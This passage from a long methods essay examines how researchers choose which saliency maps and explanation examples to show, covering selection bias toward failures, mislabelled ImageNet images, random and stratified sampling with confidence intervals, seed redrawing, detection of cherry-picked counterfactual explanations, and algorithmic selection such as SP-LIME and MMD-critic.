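The 70 percent figure is also specific to ImageNet-A, and is probably higher than for ordinary failures. When a network confuses two breeds of dog, the evidence for either breed is on the dog, so the map is likely to highlight the object. Hendrycks and colleagues removed many such cases by avoiding similar classes and by deleting images on which the true class had more than 15 percent confidence. The remaining images were more likely to be ones where something other than the object determined the answer.

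ImageNet-A also complicates the argument that shared failures indicate a problem with the data or the task. Networks that Hendrycks and colleagues had not used to filter the images failed on them too. DenseNet-121, for example, classified about 2 percent correctly. But Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that graduate students could classify about 90 percent correctly, so most of the photographs are clear enough for people to recognize. They conclude that convolutional networks share weaknesses.

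Whether every model fails on an image also depends on which models a researcher compares. In tests by Li and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 classified none of the ImageNet-A images correctly, while the stronger EfficientNet-B7 classified 38.09 percent correctly. Adding EfficientNet-B7 to a comparison of weaker networks could therefore remove a large part of the group that every model gets wrong, and researchers would lose their reason for blaming the removed photographs.

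### The missing comparison

A saliency map that misses the object helps explain a misclassification only if such maps are less common when the network classifies correctly. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, and a researcher records whether each map highlights the object. The table shows invented counts for this example.

| | Map misses the object | Map highlights the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
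| Misclassified | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correctly classified | 630 | 270 | 900 |

The maps miss the object in 70 percent of the misclassified images and 70 percent of the correctly classified ones. The network is wrong 10 percent of the time whether or not the map highlights the object, so the maps missing the object doesn't explain the errors. A researcher who examined only the misclassified images would see that most maps miss the object and might conclude that the network failed because it relied on the background.

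If the maps instead miss the object for only 90 of the 900 correctly classified images, the network is wrong on 70 of the 160 images whose maps miss the object (44 percent) and on 30 of the other 840 (4 percent). The map's position is then strongly related to failure. The counts for misclassified images are the same in both cases, so looking at more misclassified images cannot show which case holds.

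The 70 percent figure for ImageNet-A lacks this comparison, and the six correctly classified images in the sample are too few to provide it. A network can rely on the background and still be right. Hendrycks and colleagues, who looked through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, report that classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These associations cause errors when the shovel or the bird is absent but help when it is present, so a researcher who looked only at failures would miss the cases where they help.

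The choice of target class makes a fair comparison harder. A map for the predicted class has an object to highlight when the network classifies the image correctly, but may have none when it doesn't. The stingray photograph contains no volcano, so the evidence for "volcano" came from something else. Predicted-class maps could therefore miss the labelled object more often on misclassified images even if the network used backgrounds the same way in both groups. Mapping the true class in both groups avoids this problem, but as the airliner example shows, such maps can highlight the object even when the network gives its class almost no support. A careful study would therefore report both comparisons.

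Even a real difference between the groups would not show what caused it. Li and colleagues observe that objects in ImageNet-A, such as red foxes, often occupy a much smaller part of the picture than in ImageNet. A small object may be harder to classify and is also easier for a map to miss, so a misclassification and a map that misses the object could occur together without either causing the other.

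Researchers can test a suspected cause of errors by changing it and seeing whether the errors go away. Li and colleagues did this with object detectors, which find regions likely to contain an object. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 38.09 to 45.74 percent when it classified up to 20 such regions per image instead of the whole photograph. This is better evidence than saliency maps that the surroundings matter, although cropping also makes the object larger. Li and colleagues then cropped the objects by hand, and classifiers still did much worse than people, so the background cannot be the whole explanation.

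Selvaraju and colleagues used maps in a similar way to investigate a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, which was right on 82 percent of test images. The maps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The researchers tested the suspicion raised by the maps by adding female doctors and male nurses, keeping the size of each class the same, and retraining the network, which then reached 90 percent on a more balanced test set.

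In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) instead look for the cause of mistakes inside the network. They agree that diagnosing failures is crucial but doubt that ordinary saliency maps are suited to it, because the pixels that most affect a score may not be the ones that caused the mistake. For each image that ResNet-50 misclassified, they ranked the network's filters by how strongly the error depended on them, compared with other images. Switching off about 30 of the top-ranked filters corrected only 12 percent of the misclassified images, but switching off the same number of random filters corrected fewer, which links the top-ranked filters to the mistakes.

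### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

A shared failure may also mean that the label is wrong. Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, used the agreement of ten pretrained networks to find faulty images in the validation set. His examples include a photograph of a vole labelled "polecat". The networks' 1,000 classes include none for voles, and the closest is "hamster", so a network that predicts "hamster" is more accurate than the label but still counts as wrong. A saliency map for "hamster" that highlights the vole would look like a puzzling failure to a reader who trusted the label.

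Other images have a defensible label but more than one good answer. Kertész shows a scene with both a breakwater and a seashore, and a picture labelled "neck brace" that also contains sunglasses, a car and several other objects that have their own classes. ImageNet also has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", which most people would call the same thing. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) gives similar examples among images that a classifier got wrong, including a prominent spider labelled "spider web" and two breeds of corgi that are hard to tell apart. In such cases a map can highlight exactly the right part of the picture, and the only fault is in how ImageNet defines the correct answer.

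Levin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped images by the filters involved in their misclassification. The closest matches to a misclassified image were mostly confusions between the same two classes, such as Great Pyrenees and kuvasz, both large white dogs. One group contained confused beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or without their legs in view, which hid the difference in leg length. These examples fit the argument for showing images that no model classifies correctly, because the missing information would make the task hard for any network.

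Kertész's procedure relabelled an image when at least half of the networks' predictions suggested the label was wrong and those predictions included no more than two alternative labels. It removed an image when the predicted labels varied too much, or when at least two-thirds of the networks did not have the official label in their top five answers. An image that met this last condition could stay if saliency maps from a network that had succeeded placed enough weight on the object. He changed 3,565 labels (7.13 percent of the validation set) and removed 2,471 images (4.9 percent).

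The ten networks' accuracy rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points on the cleaned set. Part of this gain is circular, since their own predictions determined the changes. Four larger networks that were not used in the clean-up gained between 2.5 and 5.2 points. The error rate of one of these, EfficientNet-B7, fell from 15.1 to 9.9 percent, which suggests that faulty or ambiguous labels account for a substantial share of its apparent mistakes. But EfficientNet-B7 belongs to the same family as several of the ten, so it may share some of their errors.

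When every network misclassifies an image, the label may be wrong or the networks may share a weakness. Kertész's procedure relabels or removes any image whose official label is in no network's top five, because the saliency check needs a successful prediction. It would treat a clear photograph of a stingray the same way as a vole labelled "polecat" if all ten networks failed on both. To separate the two cases, someone has to look at the photographs and check the labels, as Hendrycks and colleagues did over several months for ImageNet-A. Without such a check, a study that displays images every model gets wrong may present dataset errors as model failures.

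### Two medical studies of misclassified scans

Two medical papers from 2026 draw very different conclusions from maps of misclassified scans. In *BrainFusionNet*, Ahad, Song and Li (2026) propose a network that classifies brain scans by tumour type with about 98 percent accuracy. They show maps of both misclassified and correctly classified scans, and conclude that the network often focuses on irrelevant or non-tumour areas, "leading to misclassifications". They do not say how they chose the scans or how often the maps miss the tumour in each group.

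Some of the mistakes that Ahad and colleagues describe are tumours that the network classified as "no tumour". If the maps explain that prediction, it is no more surprising that they fall outside the tumour than it was in the mammography example. Ahad and colleagues also warn that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights irrelevant regions, so the fault could lie in the map. In their data, misclassified scans were also darker on average, with a mean pixel intensity of 45 compared with 61 for correctly classified ones. Poor visibility could perhaps cause the mistakes and also make the maps less precise. The network made only about 131 errors on the larger of the two datasets, so it would have been practical to score the maps for all of them, along with a random sample of correctly classified scans.

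*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* compares maps from only four correctly classified scans and four misclassified ones. The maps of the correctly classified scans concentrate on one or two areas, while those of the misclassified scans look more spread out or divided. The paper describes this as consistent with less concentrated activation in the selected failures, but explicitly does not treat the difference as established, because it did not measure where the activation fell.

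The paper's full error counts support this restraint. All four failures are scans of CNV, and the network classified three as DME and one as drusen, two other retinal conditions. Over the whole test set, it misclassified 268 CNV scans, including 176 as drusen and 89 as DME. The figure therefore mostly shows the less common mistake, and the paper calls for further maps of scans wrongly classified as drusen.

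## The case for random samples

If a researcher shows saliency maps only for images the model classifies correctly, or only for images it misclassifies, readers cannot judge how common such maps are in the whole test set. Drawing the images at random from the whole test set lets readers judge this. A single random figure can still mislead by chance, but readers can calculate how large the error is likely to be.

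A random draw can also keep the maps from influencing which ones are shown, if the researcher fixes the draw before computing any maps. A researcher who has already seen the maps can reject one random draw and make another.

Hand-picking may not always matter much. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well people understood individual feature maps in a network, some hand-picked and some chosen at random. Participants did about equally well on both when the researchers analysed each type of reference image separately. Combining the types gave a significant difference (p = 0.035), but the researchers concluded that the effect, "if present, is small". The comparison had only ten participants and did not involve saliency maps, so it is weak evidence about heatmap figures.

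### Random draws in practice

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, propose gradient maps that separate pixels that would raise the class score if brightened from those that would lower it. They observe that earlier saliency papers show a few examples without explaining the choice, so a method might look better only because of the class or image shown. To prevent this, they drew a correctly classified test image at random. They print two examples in the main text and the others in an appendix.

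The draw was random, but only among images the network classified correctly, so the share left out depends on the network's accuracy. The weakest network that Llorente and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is right on 63.07 percent of test images, so the filter removes 37 percent of them. The saliency maps for those images could look quite different, but they had no chance of appearing in the figure. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their pre-trained ConvNeXt is right on 99.32 percent of test images, so drawing only from those is almost the same as drawing from the whole test set.

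In *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024) choose example images by a fixed rule rather than at random. They show the first five misclassified and the first five correctly classified test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). Their explanations are training images that the model treats as similar to the test image, rather than heatmaps. The model gave the same answer in all 100 repeated predictions for nine of the ten correctly classified images, while its answers for the misclassified images were split between classes to varying degrees.

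Anyone with the model and the dataset can check this rule, and it guarantees that failures are shown. But it also makes them look far more common than they are. Half of the displayed images are misclassified, which is about 7 times the true share for FashionMNIST test images (7.2 percent) and 100 times the share for MNIST ones (0.5 percent). Sit and colleagues put correctly classified and misclassified images in separate figures, so a careful reader will not pool them.

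Taking the first images in a file is as good as a random draw only if the order of the file is unrelated to the content of the images. In the retinal study, the two were related because the test set was sorted by disease.

The table shows what a reader can estimate under each rule. "The pattern" is any feature a reader might look for in a map, such as highlighting that falls on the object.

| Selection rule | What the displayed images can estimate |
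|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole test set | How common the pattern is in the test set |
| Random draw from one model's correctly classified images | How common it is when that model is right |
| Random draw from all-correct images | How common it is when every compared model is right |
| First five correct and first five misclassified images | How common it is in successes and in failures separately, if file order is unrelated to content |
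| Stratified sample of all-correct, mixed and all-wrong images | How common it is in each group and, after reweighting, in the test set |

Researchers also filter images for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), a study of how people perceive heatmaps, started from 12,419 images in 919 categories. The researchers excluded categories they believed would be unfamiliar, offensive or otherwise inappropriate for participants. They then computed five or six Grad-CAM maps per image and, where several looked nearly alike, kept one of them at random, which left an average of about three maps per image. These filters suit a study of perception, but they change the mix of maps. If four of an image's six maps are almost identical, only one of the four is kept, so unusual maps make up a larger share of the sample than of the original set.

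Random sampling is also used in research on language models. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two versions of a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Raters judged whether 150 randomly sampled features from one language model and 192 from another had an understandable meaning, without knowing which version each feature came from. In a similar study, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), raters saw examples from the full range of a feature's activation instead of only the strongest ones. A feature's meaning may look much clearer in its strongest examples than in weaker ones, just as a classifier's saliency maps may look clear only on images it classifies correctly.

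### How much a few random images can show

Even a perfectly random sample will often miss an uncommon pattern. If a pattern occurs in a share $p$ of the test images, each random draw misses it with probability $1-p$. When the test set is much larger than the sample, the chance that all $n$ draws miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a network's saliency map highlights a photographer's watermark in 5 percent of images. A random sample of five images has a 77 percent chance ($0.95^5$) of including none of these. To have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing one, a researcher needs 59 images, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n$ is at most 0.05.

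| Images drawn | Chance of missing a 5% pattern | Chance of missing a 10% pattern | Chance of missing a 30% pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 17% |
| 12 | 54% | 28% | 1% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

A figure with a dozen random images can reveal what a network does often, but may easily miss what it does occasionally. Even if none of twelve random saliency maps highlights a watermark, as many as 22 percent of all maps could still do so, because a pattern that common would be absent from twelve random draws about 5 percent of the time.

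A sample also gives only a rough estimate of how common a pattern is. Suppose a researcher draws 20 images at random and the map falls on the object in 14 of them, or 70 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of 50 to 90 percent. That formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve, and 20 is not a large sample. If all 20 maps fell on the object, the formula would give a range from 100 percent to 100 percent, even though 20 images can't rule out exceptions. If 19 did, the range would extend above 100 percent.

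Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both of these faults in the results of language models on a test of 20 questions. They also simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. For a simple share like this one, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With $\hat p$ as the observed share and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

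$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If 14 of 20 randomly drawn maps meet a criterion, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all maps that meet it runs from 48 to 85 percent. If all 20 do, the interval runs from 84 to 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues write about language models, but the same calculation applies to any yes-or-no judgment about randomly drawn items. It would take roughly 80 maps to narrow the interval to about ten points on either side of 70 percent.

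The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled, not for mistakes in judging the maps by eye. It is valid only if the researcher decided beforehand when a saliency map counts as falling on the object.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose that in five of the same 20 images only network A's map falls on the object, and in two only network B's does. The other 13 images do not distinguish the networks. If each of the seven remaining images were equally likely to favor either network, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45 percent of the time, so a figure showing these images gives little reason to prefer A.

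Even a properly drawn random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of language models, switched off randomly chosen components as a control. It first reported a single draw for each model, and later repeated three of these controls with eight more draws each. The original result was fairly typical for two of the models, but for the third it was 36.05 percent, the highest of the nine draws. The other eight averaged about 8 percent. The paper recommends at least five draws when a random control gives a large or surprising result. In an image study, the simplest equivalent is to draw a larger sample and put the extra maps in an appendix.

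### Stratified samples

A small random sample may contain too few failures, or none. In a test set with shares taken from real classifiers, 48.2 percent of images are all-correct, 37.5 percent mixed and 14.3 percent all-wrong. Five random images from this set will include no all-wrong image 46 percent of the time, and even 20 will include none about 5 percent of the time. A stratified sample avoids this because the researcher draws a set number of images at random from each group.

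The simplest way to decide how many images to take from each group is in proportion to the group's size. For 20 images, the exact allocations would be 9.64 all-correct, 7.50 mixed and 2.86 all-wrong. Rounding each to the nearest whole number would give 21 images, so the researcher first rounds all three down, to 9, 7 and 2. The two remaining places go to the groups with the largest fractions left over, all-wrong (0.86) and all-correct (0.64). The figure then has 10 all-correct, 7 mixed and 3 all-wrong images.

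To estimate how common a pattern is in the whole test set, the researcher finds its share within each group and weights that share by the size of the group:

$$\hat p = 0.482\,\hat p_{\text{all-correct}} + 0.375\,\hat p_{\text{mixed}} + 0.143\,\hat p_{\text{all-wrong}}.$$

The weighting matters a great deal when a researcher shows equal numbers of images from each group, but hardly at all when the numbers are proportional. Suppose one network's maps fall on the object in 90 percent of all-correct images, 70 percent of mixed ones and 30 percent of all-wrong ones. The rate over the test set is 74 percent, but an unweighted count from a figure with equal numbers from each group would give 63 percent on average.

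Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, use stratified samples to estimate a classifier's accuracy when labelling images is expensive. They recommend grouping images by how likely the classifier is to classify them correctly and drawing from each group in proportion to its size. They restate a standard result from survey statistics that, when the groups are large, the expected squared error of a proportional stratified sample is never greater than that of a simple random sample of the same size. In their experiments, the reduction in squared error ranged from none on some tasks to tenfold on others.

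Stratifying improves the estimate most when images within a group resemble one another and the groups differ. The improvement is modest in the example above, where the typical error of an estimate from 20 images falls from 9.8 percentage points to 8.8, about the same as for a simple random sample of 25. If the maps looked the same whether the models were right or wrong, stratifying would not improve the estimate. It helps most when maps of successes and failures differ widely, which is also when showing only successes does the most harm.

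Explanation researchers can form the groups with almost no extra work. They normally have a label and every model's prediction for each test image, whereas Fogliato and colleagues had to guess which images a classifier would get right.

A stratified figure also keeps some of the benefit of using only all-correct images. Its ten all-correct images still allow a matched comparison between models, and the other ten show whether the differences persist on images that at least one model misclassifies. But three all-wrong images give a very imprecise estimate. If the maps fall on the object in one of the three, the Wilson interval for that group runs from 6 to 79 percent. A researcher who mainly wants to understand failures should draw more of them and use the weights for any claim about the whole test set. Fogliato and colleagues discuss a related method, Neyman allocation, which draws extra images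 from the groups where the outcome varies most. They warn that it can do worse than simple random sampling if the researcher misjudges how much each group varies.

### Redrawing

The main objection to random samples is that readers usually cannot check them. *EfficientNet* describes its images as "randomly picked", for example, but readers cannot tell from that phrase how many draws came before the one shown.

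Redrawing can defeat the purpose of a random sample without making the phrase false. Suppose a network's maps fall on the object in about 79 percent of test images. In a random draw of five, all five maps will do so about 30 percent of the time. A researcher who wants such a figure and makes up to five draws will get one with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83.$$

With ten tries the probability is 97 percent. Because every draw was random, the researcher may sincerely describe the images as randomly selected. But readers will see a perfect record when the true rate is 79 percent, and a confidence interval that assumes a single draw will be wrong.

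Researchers can bias a random sample without being dishonest. They might run the sampling code again because one photograph is blurred, because two of the five show dogs, or because a bug in the plotting code spoiled the first figure. If they can already see the saliency maps, their decision to stop drawing new samples will probably depend partly on the maps.

A similar problem exists in training. Classifiers start from random settings, which a program generates from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same settings. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent. Picard says many researchers would accept a difference that large as a real improvement. He argues that researchers who adjust a model repeatedly and keep the best result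 may be searching for a lucky seed without realising it.

For a sample of images, the seed determines which images the program draws. Luck matters much more there than in Picard's experiment, because a draw of five images can easily contain anything from three to five good maps, while accuracy over a whole test set barely changes. Publishing the seed lets readers repeat the draw, but they still can't tell whether the researcher tried other seeds first. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 articles in language research and found that more than half used seeds in ways that it classes as risky, such as relying on one fixed seed.

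### Hinns and colleagues on detecting cherry-picking

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether outsiders can detect selective explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have received a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. The same decision usually has many valid counterfactual explanations. If the model would also have accepted her had she been a man, the bank has a motive to report the explanation about income instead.

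Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the highest-ranked of the possible explanations for a given case. Those explanations come from the provider's models and explanation methods. The provider's utility function scores each one for quality, and the scores determine the ranking, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

In a worked example from Hinns and colleagues, a loan applicant has five possible explanations, and the provider's utility function favours those that change the fewest features. The top-ranked explanation changes two, income and gender. A provider who reports a lower-ranked explanation to avoid mentioning gender has cherry-picked. But the provider can hide this by claiming to have used a different utility function, such as one that favours the smallest overall change after putting all the features on a common scale. Under that function, the top-ranked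 explanation doesn't change gender. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance". The claimed function is reasonable, but the provider chose it after seeing the explanations.

They then ask what an outside auditor could detect with three levels of access. With full access, the provider states the models, methods, utility function and seeds, and shares the code. With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this, such as a seed or the model itself. With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only the reported explanations.

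The experiments used Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations. In the full-access tests, DiCE produced ten explanations for each person, each from a different seed. The imagined provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original record, the auditor could detect the deception from the first ten people, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest available. When the provider instead claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the auditor found no discrepancies among the first ten people and eight among the first 100.

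Ten cases were not enough. If 8 percent of cases would expose the provider, a random audit of ten will include none of them 43 percent of the time.

With partial access, ordinary random variation can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation program, each time with all features available and again with the sensitive ones excluded. All 200 runs used the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, although an auditor might expect excluding features to force DiCE into explanations with more changes, and look for that. DiCE stops at the first valid explanation it finds, so its results depend heavily on chance. An auditor who did not know the seeds could not reliably tell a restricted run from an unlucky unrestricted one.

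Detection is almost impossible for an auditor who sees only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that if any model and any method are possible, the auditor can never establish that a better explanation was unavailable. They note an exception when the provider claims to use a very simple model. The explanations may then imply a pattern too complex for that kind of model to produce, which would show that the claim is false.

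They conclude that setting rules in advance is more useful than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. They recommend that developers of explanation methods let users control every seed, and that providers disclose all settings, seeds and the amount of computation used. Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should fix the seeds beforehand or require results averaged over several seeds. Auditors should rerun the stated procedure and test how much its results depend on the seeds, and regulators should agree on standard procedures for each field. But rerunning a procedure confirms only that it could have produced the reported explanation, and cannot reveal other runs that the provider left out.

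Hinns and colleagues study counterfactual explanations for tables of personal data, not the choice of images for a figure, so applying their results to heatmaps is an inference. The inference seems sound for redrawing the sample. A researcher who tries several seeds and reports one does what their imagined provider does, and a reader who reruns the code with the published seed will get the published images. A researcher can also look at the maps first and then find a reasonable-sounding rule that selects the favourable ones, which closely parallels their point about claiming a utility function afterwards.

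A misleading saliency-map figure should be easier to detect than a cherry-picked counterfactual explanation, provided that the researcher shares the model or the maps. An auditor usually cannot list every possible counterfactual, but a test set is finite, so anyone with the model and the images can compute every map and check whether the displayed ones are typical.

### What a checkable disclosure contains

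To check a random sample, a reader needs the candidate pool, the filters, the seed, the number of draws and the full set of maps.

The candidate pool is the set of images from which the researcher drew, such as the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The filters are all the criteria that removed images from the pool, including correctness, confidence and judgments about suitability, reported with the number of images left after each. The filters can matter more than the draw. *RINI* (2026), which studies generated research proposals, reports its selection in unusual detail. A program shuffled the eligible topics with a fixed seed, 20260710, so that the order was repeatable, and took the first 30. A rule for sample size set the number 30, and the researchers fixed the selection before generating any proposals for those topics. But only 32 topics were eligible, so the draw excluded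 just two. The researchers had already removed 11 of 38 candidates for lacking supporting material and had waived 124 checks. They report these decisions too, so a reader can tell that most of the selection happened before the draw.

The seed should come with the code and the order of the image files, since the same seed can give different images if either changes. A seed is more convincing if the researcher had little freedom to choose it. The seed in *RINI* looks like a date, so a long search for a favourable value is less likely, though still possible. A stronger method is to publish the pool and the code first and then take the seed from something that nobody involved controls, such as the next lottery result.

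The researcher counts abandoned draws too, and gives the reason for each. For *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), for example, the researchers listed every seed that one part of their analysis had used, and published the script that compiled the list. They discovered that two of their benchmarks shared the same random streams, so agreement between the two was not independent confirmation. A log like this helps honest researchers catch their own mistakes, but readers have to trust that it is complete, because nobody outside can see a draw that the researcher never recorded.

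Publishing the full set of maps reduces that dependence. If readers can download a map for every test image, they can make their own random draw, and the researcher gains little by repeating theirs. The files can be small. A Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells has 196 values, so at one byte per value, one network's maps for all 50,000 validation images would take up about 10 megabytes.

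## The case for choosing representative images by algorithm

Readers will look at only a few images, and much of a random sample is repetitive. If 70 percent of a network's saliency maps highlight the same part of the object, about eight of twelve random images will show that pattern, and the sample may easily miss a rare one. An algorithm can instead look for images whose maps differ from one another, so that the same number of images shows more of the network's behavior. If the researcher states the algorithm and its settings, anyone with the model and the images can repeat the selection.

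The usual formulation of the problem comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). A person is willing to examine only a limited number of explanations, which the paper calls the budget, $B$. Choosing which $B$ images or documents to show is the "pick step". Algorithms for this step define "representative" differently, so they pick different images from the same test set.

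### Covering the important features

Ribeiro and colleagues propose LIME, which explains a single prediction, and SP-LIME, which chooses which explanations to show. To explain a photograph, LIME divides it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the class score from which patches are visible, with copies closer to the original counting for more in the fit. Each patch's weight in the sum is its importance. LIME keeps only a small number of patches and sets the weights of the rest to zero.

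SP-LIME begins by explaining every candidate image. It arranges the results in an explanation matrix $W$, with a row for each image and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of the weight of feature $j$ in image $i$, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature over the whole set is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}.$$

The coverage of a set of images $V$ is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of them:

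$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\text{some image } i \text{ in } V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0]\; I_j.$$

The aim is to find the set of $B$ images with the highest coverage. Such a set is representative in the sense that it leaves out as little as possible of what the model relies on. The table gives invented weights for a school bus classifier and assumes that a program can recognise the same feature in different photographs.

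| Image | Wheels | Windows | Road | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Importance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the budget is two images. Images 1 and 2 both show wheels and windows and have a coverage of 7 each, while image 3 has 6 and image 4 has 3. The algorithm picks image 1 because it comes first in the tie. Image 2 would then add nothing, image 3 would add 2 for the road, and image 4 would add 3 for the watermark. The algorithm picks image 4, even though it had the lowest coverage at the start, and the pair covers 10 of a possible 12. Two images drawn at random would include the watermark only half the time.

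A greedy algorithm picks one image at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most coverage. Checking every possible set is infeasible for a large test set, since there are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten images from 50,000. The coverage an image would add never increases as the set grows, so the greedy algorithm always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage.

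The coverage function crudely counts a feature as covered whenever its weight is above zero. An image whose prediction barely depends on the road therefore counts the same toward covering that feature as one whose prediction depends on nothing else. This does little harm with LIME, which sets most weights to zero. But a Grad-CAM map gives many regions positive values, so a researcher who used SP-LIME with Grad-CAM would need to choose a threshold, and that choice would affect which images were selected.

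Photographs raise a more basic difficulty, because SP-LIME needs each column to mean the same thing in every row. The word "host" is the same feature in every document, but superpixel 12 may be a wheel in one photograph and sky in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing superpixels by their colours or other properties, but leave this to future work. The researcher's choice of properties then determines what counts as covered. With colours alone, the side of a red bus and the side of a red barn would be one feature, so once a figure showed the first, showing the second would add no coverage.

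Explaining every image also takes time. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an ImageNet classifier. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would take nearly a year on one machine. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey of methods for language models, mentions a proposal to choose which items to explain before explaining them, though nobody had yet applied it to text when the survey appeared. Computing time is a much smaller obstacle for Grad-CAM, which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

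### SP-LIME against random choice

Ribeiro and colleagues first used simulated users to compare their algorithm, SP-LIME, with choosing examples at random. They added ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. These features were more common in one class than the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of classifiers with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5 percentage points apart. The simulated user distrusted any meaningless feature that appeared in the explanations it saw, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on the features it distrusted. Across 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better classifier more often with SP-LIME than with random examples, especially when it saw only a few explanations.

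The test with people used two classifiers that sort online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the original posts, in which headers and the names of frequent posters reveal the label. The other was trained on a cleaned version without many of these clues. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6 percent) but less accurate on a new collection of websites about religion and atheism (57.3 percent against 69.0 percent).

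Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words highlighted in each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and selection rule had 100 participants. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 89 percent of those shown LIME explanations chose the better classifier when the algorithm had picked the documents, compared with 75 percent when the documents were random. If the two groups contained different people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 14-point difference is about 3.5 to 24.5 points.

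In another experiment, participants saw explanations of the worse classifier for ten documents at a time and crossed out words it should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and passed it to new participants, for three rounds in all. Participants removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the documents and 157 when the choice was random, and SP-LIME also led to classifiers that were more accurate on the websites.

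These results are the most direct evidence for choosing examples by algorithm, and they show a benefit over a fair alternative. But the task suited the method. The documents had shared features, the worse classifier's fault was relying on particular words, and seeing such a word once was enough to arouse suspicion. Participants did not have to judge how often either classifier relied on it. The paper's test with photographs of huskies and wolves did not compare selection rules. A similar trial with heatmaps would first need a way to match regions across photographs.

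### Prototypes and criticisms

Another approach is to choose images that represent the dataset as a whole. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) propose MMD-critic, a method that selects prototypes, which are typical images that together summarise the data, and criticisms, which are images that the prototypes summarise badly. In a talk on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) describes them as the majorities and the minorities.

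The method needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that is large when two images are similar and small when they are not. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the dataset and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the prototypes. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far the prototypes are from matching the dataset:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j).$$

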